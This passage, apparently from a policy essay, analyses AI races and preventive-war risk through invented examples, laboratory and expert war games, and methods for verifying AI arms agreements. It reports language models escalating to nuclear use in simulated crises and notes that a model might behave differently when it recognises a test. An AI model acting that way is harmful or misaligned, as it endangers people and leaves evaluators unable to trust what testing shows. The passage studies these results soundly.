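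Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is itself the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety and security, and governments will feel pressure to automate their forces before they understand the results. Automated systems on both sides could then escalate a conflict before anyone had time to intervene. Brundage adds that the nuclear rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence, hold talks and set up contacts between their armed forces, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

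An example with invented numbers helps separate the effects of speed and visibility. Suppose the yearly chance of war by miscalculation is 3 percent when AI progress is hard to observe and 1 percent when it is easy to observe, and that reaching AGI takes either fifteen years or three. The faster approach also brings a sudden power shift, which may lead to a preventive attack.

| Approach to AGI | War by miscalculation only | With a 20% chance of preventive attack on the fast path |
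|---|---|---|
| 15 years, hard to observe | 37% | 37% |
| 15 years, easy to observe | 14% | 14% |
| 3 years, hard to observe | 9% | 27% |
| 3 years, easy to observe | 3% | 22% |

*Total chance of war in the example.*

If miscalculation is the only danger, Kreps is right and the fast, observable approach is the safest. With the risk of preventive attack included, speed still lowers the risk from 37 percent to 27 when progress is hard to observe, but raises it from 14 percent to 22 when progress is easy to observe. The transparency Kreps asks for therefore weakens the case for hurrying, because it removes much of the confusion that made the slow approach dangerous.

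The result depends on the assumption that a slow approach never causes a preventive war. Krainin found that a long decline can also cause one. If the slow, observable path carried a 10 percent chance of preventive attack, its total risk would be about 23 percent, almost the same as on the fast path.

If everyone can watch a fast race, states get early notice of a sudden shift, but the shift is still sudden. In the earlier example, five years' notice only postponed the attack. Kreps's proposal would give governments better information but less time to use it. Brundage's remedies, including shared safety standards and ways to check that states follow them, could make the shift smaller or less frightening, but diplomats and engineers would need time to set them up.

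Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is much closer to Brundage's. If it is right, the long, unclear approach to AGI that Kreps fears probably won't happen, and governments that want to reduce the risk of war would gain more by making a fast race observable than by speeding it up.

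### What could make an attack less likely?

A race can make leaders want to attack, but they must also decide that attacking is a good idea. Mueller focuses on that decision and describes three ways to influence it. A state can protect its AI program so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate so that an attacker would lose more than it gained. Or it can reassure and reward its rival so that peace looks better than attacking.

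A state can protect its AI program with missile defenses, better computer security, concealment and spare capacity elsewhere. Most of the cost comes at the start, and the money may be wasted if one weak point remains. Threats of retaliation can be cheaper, especially for a country that already has a powerful military, but the rival must believe them. Threatening to answer sabotage with equal sabotage may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own weaker program to destroy the leader's.

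These approaches can conflict. A state can reassure its rival by leaving its data centers open to attack, since the rival could then punish any misuse of what the centers produce, but this exposure also makes a surprise attack more tempting. Mueller concludes that no state can maximize both protection and reassuring vulnerability. *Superintelligence Strategy* leans toward vulnerability and warns against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mueller would prefer to start with measures that have little effect on a rival's safety, such as building spare capacity and getting better at identifying attackers.

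Hiding data centers is a particularly poor way to protect an AI program. Concealment works only until the rival finds the site, and each discovery makes the rival more suspicious. A backup site that everyone knows about can also keep the program running after an attack, without adding to that suspicion.

Other proposals focus on restraint by the leading state, because its rivals may fear that it would use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. A government with this fear may attack, or rush its own AI into use without proper testing. The leading state therefore has an interest in showing its rivals, before its lead becomes overwhelming, that it will not threaten their survival.

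Sharing power is more convincing than promising restraint, which runs into the commitment problem. Mueller mentions joint AI development, technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, and a multinational project in which allies could restrain the United States. Each would leave the leader less free to dominate, whatever its later intentions.

Such restraint could require a large sacrifice. In the earlier example of a drop from 0.7 to 0.3, the leader would have to give up or share about six-sevenths of the advantage it could have gained that year to remove its rival's reason to attack. It could give up less if it had other ways to make peace attractive, as in Powell's more generous version of the problem. Sharing technology may also improve the rival's ability to attack.

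Reassurance, like MAIM, requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Under MAIM, a state that plans to sabotage a recursion has to detect one that its rival may be hiding. With reassurance, the rival can provide the evidence of restraint itself, for example by opening a joint project to foreign engineers, and it has good reason to do so if it has nothing to hide. But Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that governments pay more attention to actions than to words, so a country that races as hard as it can while promising moderation will convince few people.

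In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead of MAIM. Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy enough targets or that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and sees no obvious threshold for an attack. Arnold and MIRI raise the same objections, and the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja leaves them largely unanswered. A weakness of Mazarr's own approach is that assurances will not stop one side from secretly continuing while the other shows restraint.

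Resilience is useful in that case because its value depends less on what the rival is doing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. These defenses would reduce the shift in power, and with it the reason to attack, even for a country with poor information about its rival.

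Resilience takes time to build, however. If a backup command network takes three years to install and clear evidence of a rival's breakthrough comes nine months ahead, a government that waits for the evidence will be more than two years late. To be ready in time, it has to pay for protection against a danger that may never appear. In the United States, private companies own most of the AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist paying for spare capacity unless they are convinced they need it.

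## How do people and AI models behave when time is short or strength is hidden?

Whether a rival's breakthrough leads to an attack depends partly on what frightened leaders would do, which theorists can only assume. Researchers have looked for evidence in laboratory games played by students, crisis exercises with national-security experts, and simulations where AI models play the leaders. Unlike historians, they can rerun the same crisis with one thing changed. But few have varied warning time or the visibility of a rival's strength, so much of the evidence on either is indirect.

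### Bargaining with someone who will soon be stronger

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students, who played in anonymous pairs. In each round, player A proposed a split of one dollar, and player B could accept it or fight. Fighting cost each player 20 cents, and a lottery then gave the winner the whole dollar in that round and every later one. B had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but 30 percent from the second round on, the same drop as in the earlier example. After each round, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing for half the students and a 70 percent chance for the other half.

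In the longer game, fighting at once was worth $2.13 to B on average, while peace was worth at most $1.56, even if A gave up the entire first dollar. In the shorter game, fighting was worth 80 cents to B and peace up to $1.07, so A could prevent a fight by offering 73 cents. If everyone had played as the theory predicts, B would always have fought in the longer game and never in the shorter one.

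The students' choices were much less clear-cut. Once the students had some practice, B rejected 63 percent of first-round offers in the longer game and 51 percent in the shorter one. A gap that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Among offers of at least half the dollar, B rejected 61 percent in the longer game and 45 percent in the shorter one, a wider gap that was less likely to arise by chance.

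Many fights in the shorter game probably happened because A offered too little. The average offer there was 63 cents, which made peace worth about 70 cents to B, so B did better by fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state calculates exactly how much it must concede and offers that amount. A real government could misjudge this and cause a war that its rival would have been willing to avoid.

Every player knew from the start how large the shift would be and when it would come, and Tingley varied only how long A was likely to enjoy its new strength. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rivals may fight over a shift they can both see, but it cannot show whether hiding the shift or announcing it earlier would have helped. Fighting also cost little, about 6 percent of the average total at stake for each player in the longer game, so the result is a better guide to limited sabotage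 than to nuclear war.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) comes closer to testing hidden strength, because it isolates the effects of private information and of the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, however, private information did not significantly change how often conflict occurred. This casts some doubt on the idea that transparency prevents preventive wars, though a difference too small for the experiment to detect could still matter among states. The result also may not apply when the hidden fact is whether a shift is coming at all, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory.

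### Striking first out of fear

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) built a laboratory game that resembles Schelling's story of the homeowner and the burglar. Both players did best if neither attacked, but a substantial share of participants attacked only because the other player might attack them.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested fear and spite as motives for attack in an experiment with 176 participants. Spite was a possible motive because attacking cost the attacker a little and the victim more. The study found that fear led to attacks but spite did not.

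Staying passive is the better choice only if the other player is likely to stay passive too, though *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on how the game developed, describes it as clearly better. Suppose a player loses 1 by striking and 10 by being struck, and whoever strikes first disarms the other. A player should then strike if the chance of being attacked is above 10 percent. A worried player facing an anonymous opponent could easily put the chance higher than that. Some players may therefore have attacked to avoid a larger loss rather than out of panic. In later versions of the game, players struck more often when the risk of being attacked was higher, as this explanation predicts.

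Participants attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders. But the experimenters had created the groups for the study, so the members had none of the violent history that made attacks more likely in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data.

These games confirm that fear alone can cause a first strike. They did not test Schelling's more useful claim, that better warning would calm both sides, because the researchers varied the threat but not how much warning players had of it.

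### Experts facing an unknown AI capability

Students playing for a few dollars may be a poor guide to how officials behave. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis exercises that the American think tank ran in early 2023 with 29 people who each had at least ten years of national-security experience. The participants advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. The organizers scripted Purple to escalate in each of three rounds, from a standoff to limited strikes to a broad conventional attack on Green and its ally.

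The organizers split the players at random into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's military AI. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its forces and decision-making, while the other knew that Purple had military AI but not how much or how Purple used it. This is the most direct test of visibility among the studies discussed here.

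The groups behaved alike in most respects. They chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, aimed at similar parts of Purple's military network, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. There were hints of a difference in the first round, when mid-level pressure made up 60 percent of choices in the group that did not know Purple's AI capability and 36 percent in the group that did. The uninformed players were partly trying to find out what Purple could do. The informed players made more small gestures because they expected Purple's AI to notice them.

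A statistically significant difference appeared only in the third round, after Purple's broad attack. The uninformed group then recommended a stronger but still conventional response. Its members argued that hitting harder would make up for what they did not know and end the fighting sooner.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. With about 15 players in each group, a study can reliably detect only very large differences, such as a choice made by half of one group and more than nine-tenths of the other. Similar behavior in the early rounds therefore does not prove that visibility had no effect. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS reports about six main comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, six independent comparisons have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false positive when there are no real differences. The players in each group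 also talked to one another, so one persuasive player could have changed several votes.

In the discussions, both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, and both worried that Purple, or its automated warning systems, might mistake this for preparation to attack. They judged the risk worth taking. A state that tries to see more during a crisis may therefore make its rival think it has less time.

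Purple might have calmed matters by revealing its AI. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024) gives three reasons a state might disclose a secret capability in a crisis: to apply pressure without using force, to discourage a rival that is taking too many risks, or to make up for looking weak in a war elsewhere. These reasons come from a formal model of how a calculating state would act, not from observed behavior. The 2023 exercise offers some support for disclosure, since players who knew more responded more mildly to the broad attack. But those players had learned that their rival's AI roughly matched their own, and learning that it was far ahead might have had the opposite effect.

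In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the AI race, teams play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. The game's developers also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and made relations less stable. Organizers noticed these patterns over many sessions, without a comparison group. The patterns show that thoughtful players can imagine an attack on the leader, but not how likely one is.

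### Language models with and without a deadline

Experts' time is expensive, so they play few war games, while language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play as many as a researcher will pay for. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several language models in charge of invented nations and found that most escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set later models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action, but the models could not see the scores. Full conventional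 war scored 100, the first use of a nuclear weapon 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 games ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
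| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

*Results from Payne's simulations. The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.*

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior far more than that of the other models. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and lost to both rivals, but with a deadline it used them in every game and usually won. Claude and Gemini were about as aggressive with a deadline as without one, so Claude's fall from six wins out of six to two was mainly due to what its opponents did.

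The other models did not predict the change. In one game GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would go no further than conventional war. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. The models had full records of each other's recent moves and estimates of each other's forces, but these did not show how a rival would behave once it had no turns left. Months of good satellite pictures would not show a government how a rival would behave when its time ran out, either.

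It is unclear how much of this was due to the deadline, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges. The games without a deadline were about allies' confidence or a rising power challenging a declining one. Those with a deadline included a scenario in which the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation," and another in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government and all options had to be considered. A model might escalate because of those stakes even with plenty of time. Half of the deadline games also ended more than two turns before the deadline.

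Two pieces of evidence suggest that the deadline mattered. First, Payne reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier runs of the annihilation scenario, which had the same story but did not enforce the deadline. Second, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose a response to written crises, with and without added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. The additions raised the share of GPT-5.2's answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons by only 4.2 percentage points. Frightening words alone therefore had a modest effect on this model, though answering one question is very different from losing a crisis over 19 turns.

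Payne's samples are also small. GPT-5.2's split was none of four against six of eight, and a split that lopsided would occur about 6 percent of the time even if deadlines made no difference.

The rules also rewarded aggression. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. The eight concession options could only lose ground, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. A losing side had little reason to hold back because a catastrophic defeat counted the same as a narrow one, whereas real leaders have cities to lose. The rules therefore partly explain why the models never conceded.

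One scenario tested how the models responded to tactical warning that the enemy might launch a massive nuclear attack within hours. Their responses differed. Claude opened one game by pulling its forces back, reasoning that the intelligence could be wrong, and eventually won. In another game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by turn four.

### Would the same model do the same thing twice?

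Payne's pairs of models met in a variety of scenarios instead of replaying the same one many times. That matters because Jensen and colleagues found that such models often answer the same prompt differently when asked again. They put each prompt to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

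The result of a single game may therefore depend as much on chance as on the model. An official who asked such a system for advice once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite answer. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, either. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight, and it was the most likely to recommend no escalation at all but also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, though it did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

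The models chose nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use. Threats made up between 8 and 22 percent of their answers, depending on the model, while use stayed below 2 percent for all of them. The country they were advising affected their answers more than the frightening sentences did. They chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since the models reasoned from each country's known policies. Even so, it suggests that results from simulations with invented countries may not carry over to real ones.

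The format also limits the answers the models can give. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, the models picked it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Offering only cooperation or refusal leaves out most of diplomacy, including the bargains that could avert a preventive war.

A model may be swayed by wording. It may also recognize a test and act differently than it would in real use, or repeat what Cold War strategists wrote because their books were in its training data. Developers have replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

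### Where people and models part ways

The experts in the CSIS exercise looked for diplomatic ways out and stayed below the nuclear threshold even after a large attack, while Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most games. The two games had different rules, so these results don't by themselves show that models are more reckless than people. The CSIS exercise did not award territory for escalating, and its players made decisions in only three rounds.

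Max Lamparth and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024 by giving experts and models the same fictional conflict between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. This study is the best reason to think the difference between people and models is real, but its models are now more than two years old.

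The students and the experts responded fairly similarly to hidden strength. Private information made no significant difference to conflict among students facing a power shift, and not knowing Purple's AI capability had no clear effect on the experts until after a large attack. Both studies are too small to rule out an effect, but they give little support to the idea that uncertainty about a rival's strength is enough by itself to start a war. If the CSIS result holds up, uncertainty may do more harm once fighting has begun, by leading a state to strike harder to be safe.

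In both the laboratory and the simulations, fighting became more attractive when waiting meant a loss that the player could not later reverse. This explains two results that seem to conflict. Tingley's students fought more when the game was likely to continue, because a declining player faced many rounds of weakness. GPT-5.2 escalated more when the game was about to end, because the final turn would settle everything, whereas in an open-ended game it always had a chance to recover. Since a long future and a short deadline can both encourage fighting, the number of months of warning is a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows what a state can still do in that time.

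A government that expects a rival to gain a lasting lead in AI within a year would face both pressures at once, because it would have little time to act and the consequences would last a long time.

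## Can inspection give enough warning without making the inspected state less secure?

A government might try to gain warning time through an agreement. Its rival would promise not to build certain AI systems and would admit inspectors to buildings that satellites can photograph only from outside. The inspectors would have to find any violation early enough for someone to stop it. But the more they saw, the more they might learn about how to attack the buildings.

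### How early is early enough?

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this question for decades. The IAEA starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. According to the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, inspectors should normally be able to detect a diversion within roughly that time.

| Material | Time to convert it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
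|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

*The goals apply where the agency has not concluded that a state has no secret nuclear work. Highly enriched means at least 20 percent U-235.*

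The conversion times are estimates for a state that already has the necessary plants and has built and tested every other part of the bomb. The detection goals are too loose for such a state, because it could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors aimed to notice within a month. Even a goal equal to the conversion time would leave other governments no time to respond. The goals make more sense for a state that still has work to do on the rest of the bomb. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times but also describes targets that the agency sets for each state after studying how that state might get a bomb.

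Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding a violation each month. The IAEA's sampling plans class 20 percent as a low detection probability and 90 percent as a high one. If other governments need four months to respond, a discovery helps only when it comes at least four months before the violator finishes.

| Breakout time | Months in which detection still helps | Chance of detection in time | Chance of detection before the violator finishes |
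|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 83% | 93% |
| 6 months | 2 | 36% | 74% |
| 4 months | 0 | 0% | 59% |

*An invented example with a 20 percent chance of detection each month and a four-month response.*

With a six-month breakout time, inspectors still find about three violations in four before the violator finishes, but they find only about half of those, or 36 percent of all violations, early enough for governments to respond. In the earlier detection game, peace held once the chance of timely detection passed one in three, so 36 percent is just enough. If governments took five months to respond instead of four, the chance would drop to 20 percent, and the risk of war in that game would rise from zero to about 58 percent.

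Inspectors could check more often, but every check can produce a false alarm. In its statistical tests for missing material, the IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 5 percent. If inspectors ran a test with a 5 percent rate every month, an honest state would have about a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Inspectors can investigate an alarm before accusing anyone, but the investigation uses up some of the warning time.

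### Who acts on the finding?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought that the debate over inspection neglected what happens after a violation is detected, and in 1961 he published an article titled "After Detection—What?" Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

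*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's distinction between measures that only restore the earlier military balance and measures that leave the violator worse off than before it cheated. Restoring the balance is a weak deterrent, because a state that expects nothing worse can cheat on the principle of "heads you lose, tails we're even."

If a state loses 2 units by cheating, whether or not it is caught, and gains 40 when it succeeds, it can still expect to come out about 4.7 ahead when the chance of timely detection is 83 percent. This assumes that timely detection only undoes the gain. A penalty of about 5.7 for violators caught in time would remove the advantage, but the penalty would have to be about 66 if the chance of timely detection were 36 percent. Inspections that leave less time to respond therefore require harsher threats,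 which are harder to believe.

Iklé doubted that governments would carry out threats to respond to violations. The injured state might not want to endanger other policies over a violation it could no longer undo, and public anger fades. To deter cheating, a government must show that it is ready to spend more on defense and risk a more intense arms race, both of which hurt its own people too.

Agreements with many members have further problems. Roberts points out that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Allies also came to distrust American evidence after Washington made accusations it could not prove to them, though Roberts suspects that some found it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

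Enforcement can work. A publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences credits American verification and timely responses with helping to keep Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through its arms control violations. The United States was strong enough to respond without waiting for others. A country that relied on allies to punish a violation of an AI agreement would need their promises beforehand and a penalty that worked quickly. Cutting off chip sales would slow a violator's future growth but leave it with all the chips it already had.

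### What inspectors learn along the way

Agreements to limit arms are uncommon, even though they could save both sides money that an arms race wastes. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspection reveals too much. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it. The difficulty is that an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where its defenses are weak.

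An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. The chance that inspectors catch cheating must be high enough that the inspected state complies. And what the inspectors learn must not give the inspecting state such an advantage that it would rather exploit that advantage than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of the argument shows how these conditions can rule out every agreement. Suppose that avoiding an arms race saves 10 units, which the inspecting state can share as a reward for compliance. The other state could gain 3 by cheating but would lose the reward if caught, so the reward must be at least 3 divided by the chance of detection. The inspecting state will offer no more than 10 minus the military advantage it gains from inspection, because it would do better to exploit that advantage than to offer more. No agreement is possible if the smallest reward that deters cheating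 exceeds the most the inspecting state will offer.

| Chance of catching cheating | Reward needed | Most the inspecting state will pay if inspection exposes a lot | Most it will pay if inspection exposes half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 2 | 6 |

*An invented example. "Exposes a lot" means that the advantage to the inspecting state is 10 times the chance of detection.*

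When inspection exposes a lot, no level of inspection makes an agreement possible. Light inspection would require too large a reward, and heavy inspection would make betrayal too attractive. If inspection exposes half as much, an agreement is possible whenever the chance of detection is above about 37 percent.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. They conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. During the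 Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

A government that just wants to keep arming can also complain about spying, so the complaint alone proves little. The naval agreements between the world wars are better evidence. The powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could reliably count in the shipyards, but failed to limit the arms that would have required inspectors. A general unwillingness to disarm would not explain that difference.

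The tradeoff can be milder if inspectors measure only the fact they need to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. It required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart without studying the missile's design by using a device that measured neutrons from the warheads.

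### Watching from the air

The Treaty on Open Skies limited what observation flights could reveal by restricting their cameras. President Eisenhower had proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, but Khrushchev rejected them as spying. Under the 1992 treaty, the United States, Russia and many European countries agreed to let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their entire territory. The cameras could show objects no smaller than about 30 centimeters across, which was enough to tell a tank from a truck. Officials from the observed country flew on board, and every member could get copies of the pictures.

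A country received at least 72 hours' notice before an observation team arrived. That was long enough to move some vehicles under cover but not to hide a new base. The flights therefore gave strategic warning more reliably than tactical warning.

The United States left the treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting some flights, and Russia left in December 2021 while its forces were gathering around Ukraine. Commercial satellites photographed that buildup anyway, but treaty flights could have added pictures that rivals and allies could all accept, since both sides would have been on the plane. Governments that doubted American intelligence would have had less reason to doubt those pictures.

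Similar flights over data centers could confirm that construction had stopped, and heat sensors could show whether a site was running. Neither could show what a site was computing, so an agreement about AI models would need people or devices inside the data centers.

### Why AI may be the hardest case

Technologies differ in how much an inspector has to see and how much an inspection reveals. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe trace these differences to two features. The first is distinguishability between military and civilian uses, since inspectors must look more closely when the two look alike. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors also see much that the agreement does not cover.

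| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range ballistic missiles. Technology creates few obstacles to agreement. | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or on inspections with limited access. |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology. Inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them. | Drones, cyberweapons and space weapons. States have reached almost no agreements. |

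*Vaynman and Volpe's four groups, with examples.*

They classified 24 kinds of military technology and found that agreements had failed to emerge for almost everything in the last group, which they call the dead zone. They already knew the outcomes, which may have influenced how they classified some close cases. But the theory explains why states accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants, which distinguishability alone cannot explain. On this theory, states accepted them because an inspector at a power reactor learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or submarines.

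In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI." To check what an AI model is for, inspectors might need secrets such as its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to shorten the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use, in some cases from months to hours. In those cases, by the IAEA's reasoning, inspectors would have hours to detect the change.

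Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, similarly compare military AI with biological weapons. The 1972 convention banning these weapons still has no formal verification system. Many governments and companies do the relevant research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz think military AI is probably even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

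They also observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, whereas no comparable test exists for dangerous behavior in AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterward, so even full access would not show inspectors what it would do in a war.

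### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading AI states and companies instead of a worldwide treaty. Its members would make military AI easy to recognize. They could require weapons to carry digital watermarks, use special hardware, run on separate networks or keep auditable records of their decisions. Members would audit one another and share military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules.

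Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join the cartel for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers, and a company outside the cartel could lose their business. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they stood to lose as much as $600 million a year if member countries closed their markets to them. Governments can also lower the cost of compliance, as their customs officers do by enforcing the Kimberley Process, which keeps diamonds that finance wars out of legal trade.

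Countries have made a military technology easier to recognize before. Early American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s both countries had put their missiles in remote underground silos and kept space rockets above ground, which made military launchers much easier for outsiders to identify. Neither country had to give up a useful weapon to achieve this, because the silos also helped the missiles survive an attack.

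A watermark doesn't have that advantage, because it identifies only the systems whose owners choose to apply it. A state that wanted to cheat could leave it off and run the system in a civilian data center. To find the system, inspectors would have to examine civilian AI, the intrusion the cartel was supposed to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe expect that early habits of openness would make deception harder later, as nuclear safeguards did for Iran. That is plausible for drones and missiles that many soldiers handle, but less so for a cyberweapon that a small team can copy.

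They also acknowledge that the cartel would work only if a secret lead were short and brought a limited advantage, and if the rules did not expose information that damaged a company or its country. But if a secret lead brought only a limited advantage, rivals would have much less reason for preventive attack even without the cartel. Vaynman and Volpe also expected AGI in the early to mid-2030s and thought that breakthroughs would remain fairly public. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast and the secrecy around the recent discoveries in cryptography count against those expectations.

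### Five ways to check an AI agreement

Most recent proposals call for checking chips rather than judging a model's purpose, on the theory that a state cannot train a very powerful model without many chips.

The simplest form of inspection is a chip registry. Manufacturers would report every advanced chip they sold, and owners would report where each chip was and when it moved. Inspectors could then look for chips that had disappeared. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical for new chips, but outsiders cannot trace millions of older ones to an owner. Software can help check a chip's location by timing its replies. If a signal makes the round trip in 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because nothing travels faster than light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software of this general kind, but it was optional,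 so smugglers would not install it.

Inspectors who visit a data center can count the chips and see how they are connected, which matters because the largest training runs need fast links among thousands of chips. But inspectors who arrive on random dates, twice a year on average, have about a 39 percent chance of visiting during a three-month training run. If a response takes a month, the chance that they arrive early enough to complete it before the run ends falls to about 28 percent. Seals and cameras could cover the time between visits, but they would also reveal more about how the company works.

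Power meters run continuously, so they can show almost at once whether a site is idle, and they sometimes give clues about what it is doing. During training, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power use can rise and fall together within seconds. Serving customers produces a different pattern, which follows demand over the day. But a cheater could disguise training by running other work at the same time, and inspectors cannot tell a banned model from a permitted one by power use alone.

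To learn more, inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, compare them with the developer's records and rerun short parts of the training to verify those records. If a country had a million chips and inspectors sampled 300 a month, they would have a 95 percent chance each month of picking at least one chip from a secret training run that used 10,000 chips. For a run with 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek reported using to train V3, the chance would be about 46 percent. The sample would not include chips missing from the registry.

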